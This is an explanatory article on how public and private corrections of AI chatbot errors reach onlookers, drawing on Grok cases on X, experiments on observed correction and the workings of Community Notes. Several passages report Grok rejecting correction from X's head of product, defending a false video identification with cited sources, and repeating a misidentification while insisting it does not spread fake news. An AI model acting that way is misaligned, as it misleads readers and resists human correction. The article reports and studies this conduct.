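# Public versus private correction of AI mistakes and their effects on onlookers

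## What counts as a public or a private correction of an AI mistake?

A public correction of an AI chatbot's false answer is one that people who see the answer can also see, such as a reply beneath it or a notice from the company that makes the chatbot. A private correction, such as pressing a thumbs-down button, goes only to the AI, its maker or the person who posted the content, so it does not reach other people who read the false answer. Researchers have long studied how people correct human misinformation, but work on correcting AI systems in view of others is much newer and deals mainly with Grok, xAI's chatbot, which runs inside the social network X (formerly Twitter).

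A case from March 2026 combined several of these routes. After Israeli strikes on Tehran, a genuine video of fire burning in the drainage canals along a city boulevard spread on X. Users asked Grok to verify it, and Grok answered that it showed the 2017 Skirball Fire beside a Los Angeles freeway. According to *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*, an article by the Irish public broadcaster RTÉ, some users disputed the answer in the thread and posted footage of the 2017 fire. Others added corrections through Community Notes, X's system in which users write and rate short notes, some of which then appear under a post. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, told Grok in the same thread to "revise your understanding based on the Community Note". Grok replied that it had checked its sources again and that the clip still matched the California fire.

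In this case, the askers were the users who asked Grok the question, the maker was xAI, and the correctors ranged from ordinary users to an executive of the platform. An onlooker is someone who sees an AI's false statement, and perhaps its correction, without having asked the question or made the correction. Many people who watched the Tehran video probably never scrolled down to Grok's answer, so they were not onlookers.

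Grok on X is a public AI assistant, meaning an AI account whose answers appear in threads that others can read. A user tags the account in a post, usually a reply to somebody else, and the answer appears underneath within seconds. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, sampled 169,137 such exchanges from March to May 2025 and found that 79.8% of the requests were replies in an existing thread. Most other assistants on social platforms, including Meta AI on Instagram, answer only in private chats.

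Grok's mistake in the Tehran thread was to reject genuine footage. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, distinguish this kind of misperception, doubting an accurate post, from the more familiar one of believing an inaccurate post. The distinction underlies discernment, which is how well a person tells true claims from false ones. A correction that made readers warier of all war footage would not have improved their discernment, since this footage was real. The type of mistake also affected where a correction could appear. X displays notes that flag a post as misleading but, as Wack and Warren explain, not notes that vouch for a post. No visible note under the video could therefore confirm that it was genuine, but a note on Grok's answer could qualify for display.

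### The channels of correction

The table sets out the main channels as they would apply to a false answer from a public AI assistant.

| Channel | Who can see it | Does it sit with the error? | Does it reach people who have already read the error? | Can it change the AI's later answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User reply | Anyone who opens the thread | Yes, further down the thread | Only the person addressed and readers who come back | Possibly, if the AI searches public posts or its maker trains on them |
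| Crowd note | Contributors at first; everyone who sees the post once the note qualifies | Yes, directly under the post | Some of them: X notifies users who liked, reposted or replied | Yes, if the AI reads the note, though not reliably |
| The AI's own follow-up | Anyone who opens the thread | Yes, if it comes in the same thread | Only the person addressed and readers who come back | Not by itself |
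| Maker's public notice | Followers of the maker and readers of press reports | Usually not | By chance | Not by itself, though a fix may go with it |
| Thumbs-down | The maker's staff or systems | No | No | Possibly, as training data |
| Report form | The maker's reviewers | No | No | Possibly, if the maker acts on it |
| Legal request | The maker's staff | No | No | Possibly, if the maker accepts it or the law compels it |
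| Silent fix | Nobody outside the company | No | No | Yes, unless the maker only deletes the answer |

A crowd note on X starts with limited visibility, and X shows it to everyone only if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. A scoring rule that favours notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree is called a bridging algorithm, and a note that everyone can see under the post is called a displayed note. X's teams cannot edit the notes.

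Displaying a note does little for readers who have already moved on. A follow-up notice is a message telling people who already saw or shared an error that it has been corrected. Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026) reports that X notifies users who liked, reposted or replied to a post once a note on it has been visible for 24 hours. In July 2026 Elon Musk announced that X would also send these users a direct message, but he gave no date. Someone who read and believed the post without liking, reposting or replying to it would receive nothing under either arrangement. Even people who receive a notice may still be influenced by the error, because a false claim tends to shape a person's reasoning after that person has seen and accepted its correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect.

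Private channels differ more in form than in who can see the correction. Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* lists three for its chatbot Gemini: a "Bad response" button, a problem report and a separate form for legal complaints. Trained reviewers read the feedback and the conversation it concerns, and Google may use both to improve its models. The page doesn't mention notifying other users who received the same answer. X may also use a thumbs-down on Grok and the related conversation for training, even when the user has opted out of training in general.

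X may also share public posts with xAI as training data, and Grok can search those posts while composing an answer. A public correction can therefore change what the AI tells the next person without any retraining. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab followed Grok's answers about one inauthentic video during the Israel-Iran war of June 2025. According to its report, *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), the earliest screenshot of a Community Note on the video dates from 2:39 p.m., and Grok began citing the note a minute later. Grok cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was inauthentic, but in other answers from the same period it still said the footage appeared real. In the Tehran thread, Grok kept its answer even after Bier had pointed it directly to the note.

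A notice from an AI's maker usually addresses a pattern of behaviour. When Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated answers in May 2025, xAI publicly blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's question. Such a notice explains the fault to the public, but someone who read a wrong answer has to come across the notice separately.

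A silent fix is a change to a model or its output without telling those who saw the earlier error. Deleting an answer without explanation has the same effect. In a March 2026 reply on X, Grok mistook a fire at Glasgow Central Station for one in Tel Aviv. The reply has since disappeared, and RTÉ does not report who removed it. Deletion protects future readers of the thread, but someone who had already read the reply would be left with the false location and no sign that anything had changed.

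### Degrees of visibility

Public and private are better understood as two ends of a range. Anyone can read Grok's answers, but Bobek and colleagues found that they rarely reach people other than the user who asked. A reply correcting one of these answers is a step deeper in the thread and may well have even fewer readers. Crowd notes seldom make up for this small audience. Wack and Warren identified 5,384 replies that users had asked Grok to check in early 2026, and only one carried a displayed note. Those were the posts users asked about, not Grok's own answers, but Grok's answers are also replies, so displayed notes on them are probably rare too.

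Material meant for a restricted group can also reach the public. In October 2025, a draft Community Note claimed that an MSNBC clip of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. Only certain X users could see the draft, and it never met X's requirements for public display. Screenshots of it spread anyway, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it that has since been removed. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) reported in *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) that the note was wrong and that people publicly accused the network of manipulation.

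A one-to-one chat can also become public, and a false answer first given to one user can then reach many readers. xAI lets users create a public link to a Grok conversation, and a search engine may index the page if the user posts the link openly (xAI, 2025).

### How an AI mistake differs from a human one

A person's false post spreads mainly when others copy or share it, and a correction can sometimes follow the copies. Meta's *Community Notes*, the company's description of its crowd-note system, provides for notes on reshares of a post and, if contributors agree, on identical or nearly identical posts. A chatbot can generate the same error again in different words and in a different place, for someone who never saw the first answer, so correcting one instance doesn't correct the others.

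Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, has tested how often this happens. From February 2026 its reporters put neutrally worded questions to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about claims they were checking, then asked again after publishing their articles. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. Several models often failed on the same item. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and a Gemini model all accepted a fake picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window as real. Every model that had failed on it answered correctly once the fact-check was online. But six of the 39 errors came after publication, and five of those repeated a mistake the article had corrected. In the sixth, Grok no longer accepted a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but denied that he was the mayor.

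OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had tested the models through a developer interface, which differs from the products most people use, and Google added that the Gemini versions were out of date. The count also lacks a total number of questions, so readers can't calculate an error rate from it. It does show that the same error can appear in several models and persist after a correction is published. Public repetition of errors continued into the autumn. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) reports that in September Grok repeatedly called an altered photograph of a White House dinner authentic, while ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it.

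Public correction also affects reputation differently when the mistake is an AI's. A person corrected in public may feel embarrassed and retaliate, and the prospect of a quarrel discourages people from correcting others. Bode and Vraga (2025), in *Observed Correction*, found that many people value corrections on social media but hesitate to make them. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (2026) examines the problem from the corrector's side, using a sample of 50 corrections that people made themselves and 50 that they made through Grok. When an AI made the mistake, the corrector doesn't face an embarrassed author, though a user who relied on the AI's answer in an argument may still take offence.

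When an AI mistake is corrected, the reputations at stake belong to people and companies. The chatbot has no reputation of its own to feel hurt about, even if its text sometimes reads as though it had. In August 2025 Grok misidentified a news agency photograph of a malnourished girl in Gaza as a picture from Yemen, and users then publicly accused a French lawmaker of spreading disinformation for sharing the authentic photograph. When challenged, Grok answered "I do not spread fake news", and it gave the same wrong answer the next day. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) reports that in the Glasgow case Grok apologised and accepted that it had misidentified the video. People who apologise stake their reputation on their changed position, but Grok's apology was a reply in one conversation and gave no assurance about what it would tell another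 user.

Many AI mistakes have no onlookers because they occur in one-to-one chats. If a thousand people separately receive the same false answer, none of them can see another's objection. If one of them gives the answer a thumbs-down, only the company sees it. Only the company could notify the others, and only while it still has the conversations. For example, xAI deletes chats held in its Private Chat mode within 30 days, with exceptions for safety and legal reasons.

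### Judging a correction by its audience

Researchers have mostly asked whether a correction changes the mind of the person corrected. In *New Frontiers in Fighting Misinformation*, Alani and Burel (2025) object that a social media post usually has an audience, which may see the false claim, the correction and the poster's reaction. They want measures of success to include that audience. In their view, a correction that fails to persuade its target still counts as a good outcome if it leads bystanders to revise their beliefs or stops them sharing the claim.

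Their article is a short argument for a research programme and reports no experiment on bystanders, but it suggests why they received so little attention. Almost all tests of corrections have used questionnaires, crowdsourced participants or laboratory simulations, and researchers who want to work in natural settings depend on platforms for data and consent. It is far easier to ask participants what they believe before and after a correction than to find strangers who happened to read one.

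The neglected effect is called observed correction, which means watching someone else be corrected and possibly changing one's own beliefs as a result. In their book on it, Bode and Vraga draw on eleven experiments and seven surveys to conclude that seeing such corrections makes people's understanding more accurate. They studied people correcting other people, so applying their conclusion to an AI's mistakes is an inference.

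Bier's correction in the Tehran thread failed to correct Grok, which repeated the error. Its effect on the audience is unknown, since nobody measured what readers of the thread came to believe. Those readers also saw Grok's reply to Bier, which a simple before-and-after test leaves out. The reply cited footage from the BBC, Al Jazeera and the Associated Press in defence of the wrong answer.

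## Do onlookers change their minds when they see someone else corrected?

Researchers have run many experiments on exchanges between people that resemble the Tehran thread. Participants typically read an imitation social media feed that contains a false post. Some also see replies correcting it, and the researchers then compare what the groups believe. People who see a correction usually believe the false claim less than people who don't, although the difference is often small and sometimes indistinguishable from chance.

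The gap between participants who see a correction and those who see the false post without a reply also estimates what onlookers lose when a corrector chooses the private route. Onlookers can't see a private correction, so they are in the same position as participants who see no reply. The estimate holds only while the false statement stays up unchanged, and a private report may lead the maker to delete or alter it.

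A more direct test would deliver the same correction publicly in some groups and privately in others, then ask onlookers in both what they believe. No published experiment appears to have done this. The closest work, *Changing a View Is Not Amending a Record* (Liu, 2026), simulates communities of 36 artificial agents, some of whom publicly accuse somebody on partial evidence. All the agents then receive fuller evidence and update their private judgement. In each round, every agent makes a new statement and has an even chance of being able to revise the original accusation.

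Liu compared two versions of a model, one in which neighbours respond to an agent's current statements and one in which they respond to the accusation still on record. Among agents who had privately come to reject their own accusation, 30% had still not amended it after 24 rounds when neighbours followed current statements, compared with 49% when neighbours followed the record. The gap disappeared when agents could revise the accusation in every round. The result shows how an error can persist after its author has changed their mind if the original statement stays in place, but it isn't evidence about people, because Liu's agents respond to old statements only as the model requires.

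### Experiments with a single round of correction

Vraga and Bode (2017), in *Using Expert Sources to Correct Health Misinformation in Social Media*, tested whether onlookers respond differently to a correction from a stranger than to one from a health agency. According to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations, 1,384 participants viewed a simulated Twitter feed in which an unknown user shared a news story blaming the Zika outbreak on genetically modified mosquitoes. The reply always contained the same information, but it came from another user, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or from both in turn.

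A reply from the CDC reduced belief in the mosquito story, especially among people who had believed it beforehand, but a reply from one user alone did not. Belief fell furthest when the user replied first and the CDC second. When the CDC replied first, the user's reply slightly weakened the CDC's effect. In *Expert organizations can be effective in correcting health misinformation on social media*, Vraga (2017) adds that the user's reply then confused some people who hadn't believed the story, and advises users not to reply once an expert organization has answered.

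The result for the lone user is hard to interpret because Vraga and Bode compared people who read the story and the user's correction with people who saw no post about Zika. If the story raised belief in the error and the correction brought it back to its starting point, this comparison would show no effect. Estimating how a private correction affects onlookers' beliefs would require a comparison group that saw the story without a reply.

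In September 2018, for *Do the right thing* (2020), Bode, Vraga and Tully showed 610 people a simulated Twitter feed containing a meme that claimed pasteurisation kills the nutrients in raw milk. One group saw no replies to the meme. In three other groups, two users replied that the claim was false and linked to the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration. The replies gave the same facts in each of these groups, but their tone was neutral in one, sympathetic in another and insulting in the third.

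Belief in the claim was lower in all three corrected groups than in the group without replies, and tone made no difference. One of the replies also mentioned that pasteurisation protects people from bacteria. Participants who read it were less likely to think raw milk was safe, even though the meme hadn't mentioned safety, so a reply can correct a related error at the same time. However, people who read the insults rated the original post as less civil, although its wording was the same. The insults were fairly mild, scoring 4.08 out of 7 for incivility, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of serious abuse.

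*The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (Altay, Andı, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that found weaker effects. In March 2021, the researchers recruited 1,000 people each in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom and showed them nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. One group saw no comments. The other two groups saw a user's short correction under four of the false posts, one group with a link to a news organisation's fact-check and the other without. Participants rated each claim from 0 (not at all accurate) to 3 (very accurate). The table shows how far the corrections lowered those ratings, in points and as a percentage of the rating without a correction.

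| Country | Correction without a link | Correction with a link |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.01 (1.2%) | 0.07 (8.2%) |
| Brazil | 0.08 (5.7%) | 0.10 (6.9%) |
| India | 0.08 (5.0%) | 0.16 (10.8%) |

Only the reduction in India with a link was statistically significant. The results for willingness to share the posts were similar, and the only significant reduction (11.6%) was again in India with a link. Some of the Brazilian results became significant under a different statistical method, although their size didn't change. The effects were all in the expected direction, but an onlooker who reads one short correction from a stranger will probably change their mind only slightly.

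### When the person corrected argues back

Those experiments end with the correction, but people in real threads often keep arguing. In *The Challenge of Debunking Health Misinformation in Dynamic Social Media Conversations*, Mourali and Drake (2022) recruited 500 US residents in October 2020 and analysed responses from 479 of them. Participants answered questions about their attitudes and intentions towards wearing masks in public, read a Reddit thread and then answered the same questions again.

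The thread began with a user claiming that masks cause a new disease called "mask mouth". One group saw only this post, and a second group also saw a correction from an account named Health_Scientist. A third group saw both posts, then saw the user attack the correction and repeat the claim. A fourth group saw all of this and a further reply from Health_Scientist.

Participants who saw only the false claim became less favourable to masks. Those who also saw the scientist's correction ended up 0.48 points more favourable than that group on a seven-point scale. When the corrected user argued back, the score was 0.73 points lower than after the correction alone, which more than cancelled the gain. A further reply from the scientist made no significant difference.

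Onlookers found the user's argument less convincing after the correction, and the user's rebuttal didn't change that. But the rebuttal did make them less sure that there is an objectively true answer to whether people should wear masks. Mourali and Drake found that average agreement that such an answer exists dropped from 6.18 to 4.96 out of 7 after the user argued back. This doubt accounted for about a fifth of the rebuttal's effect on attitudes. Onlookers' willingness to share the thread also fell after the correction and didn't recover.

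The rebuttal contained an image while every other post was plain text, so the image may have caused some of the effect. Whether people should wear masks is also partly a policy question, so readers may be quicker to decide that it has no true answer than they would for a factual question, such as where a video was filmed.

### Corrections of true claims

The main objection to public correction is that it also works when the corrector is wrong. Vraga and Bode tested this in *Correcting What's True* with two headlines that people in a pre-test had found about equally implausible. The true one reported that a "zombie tick" bite can make people allergic to red meat. The false one said that fluoride in public water was reducing intelligence. The 682 students in the analysis each saw one of the stories in a simulated Facebook feed. Beneath it, two users called the story either completely true or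 completely false and linked to fact-checks whose headlines did not indicate whether it was true.

The students' beliefs and their intentions to avoid ticks or fluoridated water followed the replies, as strongly for the true story as for the false one. Vraga and Bode note that later research has suggested a possible effect of fluoride during pregnancy, so the false headline was less clearly false than they had intended. That doesn't weaken the result for the true story, where two confident strangers made readers less accurate. However, every student saw replies that either endorsed or rejected the story, and the difference between those two groups is probably larger than the difference between seeing a rejection and seeing no replies.

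The experiment also varied what the person sharing the story said about it. Calling the story bogus had no effect on belief, and only 43% of students could correctly recall the sharer's position immediately afterwards. People often post screenshots of a chatbot's mistakes to mock them. If the finding applies to screenshots, some readers will absorb the mistake without noticing that the poster is mocking it.

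Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of the Crowd*, found the same problem across a much wider range of subjects. Their experiments in the UK, Italy and Germany used 47 posts taken from real online content and produced more than 170,000 observations. Critical comments generally lowered the perceived accuracy of false posts by 0.10 to 0.16 points on a four-point scale. Comments that wrongly disputed true posts had effects of a similar size, even when the post carried a news outlet's logo. More likes, more comments or a fact-checking link made no consistent difference. Stöckel and colleagues infer that readers treat a critical comment as a warning and process it rather superficially.

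If readers believe a post less whenever someone disputes it, public correction improves their discernment only when people dispute mostly false posts. In *Social Correction on Social Media*, Vithanage, Ransom and colleagues (2025) asked 150 Australian undergraduates to judge 20 claims, half of them false, write a comment on each, and then say whether they would post it. Among the comments they were willing to post, 79% of those disputing a claim were about false claims, while 68% of those endorsing a claim were about true ones.

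The 79% figure depends on the mix of true and false claims. If students disputed each kind at the same rate as in the study, but only one claim in ten in their feed was false, about 70% of their disputes would concern true claims. People who correct others also aren't always the best informed. Vithanage and colleagues note that Bode and Vraga (2021), in *Correction Experiences on Social Media During COVID-19*, found that people with misperceptions about the virus were more likely to dispute others.

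Private channels have an advantage when the user's correction is wrong. If a user gives a thumbs-down to a correct answer, nobody reading the thread is misled, and the company can ignore the report. The same mistake in a public reply may leave onlookers with less accurate beliefs than before. The rating stage in crowd-note systems is meant to reduce this risk.

### Effects on posts that nobody corrected

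Corrections may also change how people judge other posts. When some false posts carry a warning, readers may assume that posts without one are accurate, which is known as the implied truth effect. Warnings on some posts may also make readers doubt everything, including accurate news. Altay and colleagues cite 2020 work by Pennycook and colleagues, which found that fact-checking warnings affected how people judged other posts. Stöckel and colleagues cite 2020 research by Clayton and colleagues, in which Facebook's warning labels made people too sceptical of legitimate news.

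Altay and colleagues tested for both effects and found neither. They left two of the six false posts uncorrected, and participants who saw corrections elsewhere rated these two about the same as participants who saw none. Ratings of the three true posts didn't change significantly either. Across all these comparisons, the differences ranged from −0.06 to +0.04 points. The corrections themselves lowered belief by at most 0.16 points, so the experiment could have missed a spillover of a few hundredths of a point.

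The contrast with earlier research may reflect who issues the warning. A platform that labels some posts may appear to check all of them, so a missing label could look like approval. Readers don't expect strangers in the comments to check everything. Community Notes resemble both, since users write them but X displays them under the post. Displayed notes on replies appear to be very rare, but a reader could wrongly take the absence of one under a Grok answer as a sign that contributors had found nothing wrong with it.

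### Why the estimates differ

A correction can't reduce belief much among people who hardly believe the claim to begin with. The percentages in Altay and colleagues' results imply that, without a correction, British participants rated the false posts at about 0.85 out of 3, compared with about 1.5 in Brazil and India. In percentage terms, a correction with a link reduced belief more in the UK than in Brazil. The Zika experiment also fits this explanation, because the corrections had more effect on people who initially believed the mosquito story.

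Evidence is mixed on whether it matters who makes the correction. The CDC succeeded in correcting the Zika story where an ordinary user had failed. Altay and colleagues mention a meta-analysis in which experts also did better than non-experts, but it compared separate studies that differed in other ways. They report that experiments which change only the corrector's name tend to find that content matters more than source. In one, the World Health Organization and anonymous Facebook users had similar effects.

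Studies also disagree about whether links help. Vraga and Bode (2018), in *I do not believe you*, found that a user's correction about Zika worked only if it included a source, on both Facebook and Twitter. Altay and colleagues found no significant benefit from a link, though belief fell further with a link than without one in all three of their countries, so a small benefit remains possible. Their participants could see a preview of the fact-check but couldn't open it.

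The length and number of replies might also explain why the raw-milk experiment produced clearer results than Altay and colleagues did. Its participants saw two replies, while Altay and colleagues used a single short comment. However, researchers haven't shown that more detail helps. *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe*, a 2021 experiment with 2,228 people who had said they would share a false story, compared simple explanations with detailed ones and direct wording with hedged wording, and found minimal differences. Those participants were being corrected on their own choices, so onlookers could respond differently.

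Experiments with simulated feeds probably overestimate how much corrections change onlookers' minds. In both the raw-milk and the tick experiments, participants had to stay on the page for 15 seconds before they could continue. Even then, only 41% of the students in the tick and fluoride experiment could correctly say what position the replies had taken. On a real platform, many people never open the replies. Researchers also ask participants how accurate each post is, which draws their attention to accuracy. On the other hand, participants mostly saw corrections from strangers, and a correction from a friend might be more persuasive. Most of the experiments measured belief within minutes, so they can't show how long any change lasts.

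### How often people see corrections

Public correction can help onlookers only if someone makes a correction and the onlookers notice it. Tang, Vraga and colleagues (2024) surveyed people in the United States, the UK, Canada and France in early 2021 for *Who reports witnessing and performing corrections on social media*. Among those who had seen misinformation in the past month, 41.5% to 56.3%, depending on the country, said they had also seen someone corrected. About a quarter said they had corrected someone themselves.

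The true figures are probably lower. Tang and colleagues expect many people to overestimate how often they see and make corrections, because studies of actual posts find far fewer corrections. Older people, less educated people and people on the political right were less likely to report seeing corrections.

In *Value for Correction*, Bode and Vraga (2021) surveyed people in the US in March 2020 about COVID-19 misinformation in the previous week. Of those who had seen some, 51% had seen a correction and 35% had corrected somebody. Among all respondents, the figures were 34% and 23%, according to Good Authority's *Americans are fighting coronavirus misinformation on social media*. Most respondents (69%) agreed that people should respond when they see misinformation, but 53% thought that responding encourages trolling, and 47% thought it just confuses everyone.

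The Australian students in Vithanage and colleagues' experiment were similarly reluctant, and were willing to post a comment on only 21% of the claims they thought false, compared with 26% of those they thought true. Such reluctance makes the few corrections that do appear more reliable, since the students were more confident and more often right about the claims they chose to dispute. It also means that most errors go unchallenged, so onlookers see no correction, just as they wouldn't if it were made privately. None of this research measured how often people notice or correct an AI's mistakes in public.

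### What carries over to an AI's mistakes

The false statements in these experiments came from people or news outlets, never from an AI, so applying the results to Grok or ChatGPT is an inference. The basic effect probably carries over, because a reader who sees a sourced objection beneath a chatbot's answer has much the same information as one who sees it beneath a person's post. The risk of wrongful correction probably carries over too. Users can persuade onlookers that a correct AI answer is false, and an AI can persuade them that an accurate post is false, as Grok may have done in the Tehran thread.

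An AI's answers can change what people believe. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that participants switched to the AI's opposing position in 21% of all cases. Those cases include ones in which the AI already agreed with the participant. But participants were reading answers addressed to them, and nobody knows whether onlookers are as easy to persuade. The value of a public correction depends partly on this. Someone with no idea where a video was filmed might readily accept an AI's confident answer, and a correction would then have more room to change beliefs than it had with Altay and colleagues' British participants.

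The AI's response to being corrected is a larger uncertainty. Grok rejected Bier's correction and offered what looked like further evidence, much as the user in Mourali and Drake's thread responded to the scientist. If onlookers react to a chatbot as Mourali and Drake's participants reacted to that user, one such answer could eliminate the benefit of the correction. A chatbot can also admit its mistake at once, as Grok did over the Glasgow fire. None of the experiments described here included a poster who did so, so they can't show whether an admission makes the correction more convincing to onlookers.

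Seeing an AI corrected might also change how onlookers view the AI in general. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examined how people use AI recommendations when estimating probabilities. When participants had largely ignored a recommendation that contradicted a strong belief, they adjusted their estimate on the next task in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% otherwise. These episodes were concentrated among participants who seldom adjusted their estimates anyway, which may explain the difference. Participants also worked alone and judged the AI for themselves, without seeing a public correction.

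Researchers could fill much of this gap by adapting existing designs. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) measures belief in a conspiracy theory before a conversation with an AI, right after it, and again after a debriefing. The debriefing is in effect a private correction, since only the participant receives it. To study onlookers, researchers could recruit other people to read the same conversation, show the debriefing to a random half of them, and ask all of them what they believe.

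## How do crowd-written notes work, and how many onlookers do they reach?

A Community Note has to win a vote among contributors before the public sees it, whereas a reply to a false post appears as soon as somebody writes it, whether or not it is right. The vote keeps many weak or mistaken notes from the public, but it usually takes hours, and people keep reading the post while it happens. In a study of posts from 2023, an average post with a displayed note got about 63% of its views before the note appeared. In samples of false election posts, most had no displayed note.

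None of the studies below separates posts by AI accounts from posts by people, so applying their results to an AI's mistakes is an inference.

### From request to display

A note may begin with a request from an X user, who can also suggest a source that shows why the post is misleading. X also counts informal signals, such as a user asking Grok under a post whether it is true, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs the system. These signals determine which posts X offers to AI note writers. X also shows requests to people with "top writer" status, which only 3.5% of the human writers active in June 2026 had earned.

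Even without a request, contributors can leave notes on any X post, which would include one of Grok's answers. To become a contributor, a user needs an account more than six months old, a verified phone number and no violations of X's rules. New contributors can only rate other people's notes until they build up a record. A draft note is a short text, normally with a link to a source. Other contributors rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can tick reasons such as "good sources" or "note not needed".

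An algorithm then gives the note one of three statuses. Everyone on X sees notes that are "currently rated helpful". The others are either "currently rated not helpful" or stay at "needs more ratings". A note effectively needs ten ratings to be rated helpful and five to be rated not helpful. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the notes at "needs more ratings" had fewer than ten ratings, so many notes fail because too few people look at them. Among human-written notes that had collected enough ratings or already had a final status, 10.4% were displayed and 9.0% were rated not helpful.

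A displayed note can also disappear. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note on a post claiming that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine under the guise of vitamin B shots. A contributor proposed the note on the day of the post, and it was rated helpful about three hours later. The account behind the post then asked more than 160,000 subscribers on Telegram to vote the note down. After about a day the note lost its helpful status, so anyone who opened the post after that would have seen no correction. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, found at least twenty other cases in which this or another channel urged subscribers to rate notes.

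### The bridging algorithm

A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp display whatever notes it liked. X instead uses a bridging algorithm, which tries to separate a note's general appeal from its appeal to one side. It codes each rating as 1 (helpful), 0.5 (somewhat helpful) or 0 (not helpful), and models it like this:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

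The overall mean is the same for every rating. The rater intercept describes how generous a person's ratings are in general. The two factors are positions on a scale that the algorithm infers from the ratings, without data on anyone's politics. The predicted rating rises if the rater's and note's factors have the same sign and falls if the signs differ. In practice, the scale closely follows political ideology, with negative numbers for left-leaning rating patterns and positive numbers for right-leaning ones. The note intercept is what remains after accounting for generosity and ideology, and X displays the note if this number is high enough. X's public guide to the algorithm has used 0.40 as the main threshold, although the live system also runs variants of the model and further checks.

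Suppose the overall mean is 0.30, every rater intercept is zero, and all raters belong to one of two camps, with factors of −1 and +1. A hundred people rate each of two notes. Note A is a partisan attack, and 90 of its raters come from the camp it pleases. Note B is a factual correction with 50 raters from each camp.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from the −1 camp | 1.00 | 0.80 |
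| Average rating from the +1 camp | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Average of all 100 ratings | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Note factor | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| Note intercept | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Displayed at a threshold of 0.40? | No | Yes |

For a rater in the −1 camp, the model's prediction for Note A is 0.30 + 0.20 + (−1 × −0.50), which equals 1.00. For a rater in the other camp, it is 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.50, or zero. Note A has the higher average rating, but its factor explains most of its support, so its intercept is too low to pass. Note B passes because both camps find it fairly helpful.

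The example leaves out a penalty that pulls every note's intercept towards zero. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that this penalty has a fixed strength, so it shifts the intercept less as a note receives more ratings. If the penalty weighed as much as one extra rating, Note B's intercept would be 0.36 after four evenly split ratings and 0.41 after ten. A good note on an obscure post can therefore fail because few contributors see it.

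The algorithm measures agreement between people who usually disagree, not accuracy, though the two often coincide. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Allen and colleagues in which 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines were judged entirely accurate. That is reassuring given the finding that onlookers respond about as strongly to wrong corrections as to right ones. But an accurate note can fail to win agreement when one side has a strong motive to reject it.

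In the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election, a rumour spread that a challenger had received none of 24,000 votes. One post repeating it was viewed 4.6 million times. DiResta reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that people and AI writers submitted more than 50 notes correcting the claim. None was displayed, though not for lack of ratings.

### What a displayed note does to a post

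Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, estimated what would have happened to posts if their notes had never appeared. Between March and June 2023, they followed 40,074 posts with proposed notes, recording reposts, likes, replies and views every five minutes. Of these, 6,753 eventually displayed a note.

For each of those posts, Slaughter and colleagues built a synthetic control, a weighted average of other posts chosen so that its history matches the real post's until the note appeared. They drew the other posts from the 33,321 whose proposed notes were never displayed. Any difference between the two over the next 48 hours is the estimated effect of the note. As a check, they pretended that each note had appeared an hour earlier than it did and, as expected, found no effect during that hour.

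The table gives the averages per post 48 hours after the note appeared.

| | Expected without a note | Observed with a note | Fall in activity after the note | Fall over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 2,230 | 1,975 | 45.7% | 11.4% |
| Likes | 16,045 | 13,961 | 43.5% | 13.0% |
| Replies | 2,280 | 2,113 | 22.9% | 7.3% |
| Views | 2.90 million | 2.73 million | 14.0% | 5.7% |

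The last two columns differ so much because notes arrive late. When a note appeared, only about a quarter of the reposts an average post would have received without it were still to come, so cutting those by 45.7% reduces the total by 11.4%. About 41% of views were still to come, so cutting those by 14.0% reduces the total by 5.7%. The reduction after a note appears is useful for judging how well the note works once people can see it. The reduction in the total is closer to the system's effect on everyone who might have come across the post.

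The same figures allow a rough estimate of how many onlookers a note reaches. The average post had about 1.7 million views before its note appeared and about 1.0 million afterwards. These are views, not people, and a few very popular posts raise the average a lot. Some later viewers will also have scrolled past without reading the note.

Views probably fell less than reposts because a person who sees the note can decide not to repost, while X may keep showing the post to others. Posts with notes also had shorter chains of people reposting from one another than synthetic controls that gained the same number of reposts. Reductions were larger for posts with images or video and for notes written in simpler language. In absolute terms, notes had the most effect when they appeared early or on very popular posts.

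A later version of the study, covering 40,078 posts and 6,757 displayed notes, estimates that reposts fell by 46.1% and views by 13.5% after the note. Over a post's whole life, it estimates falls of 11.6% for reposts and 5.5% for views. All four figures are within half a percentage point of those in the earlier version. *PNAS*, the journal that published the study, issued a *Correction for Slaughter et al., Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion* in March 2026.

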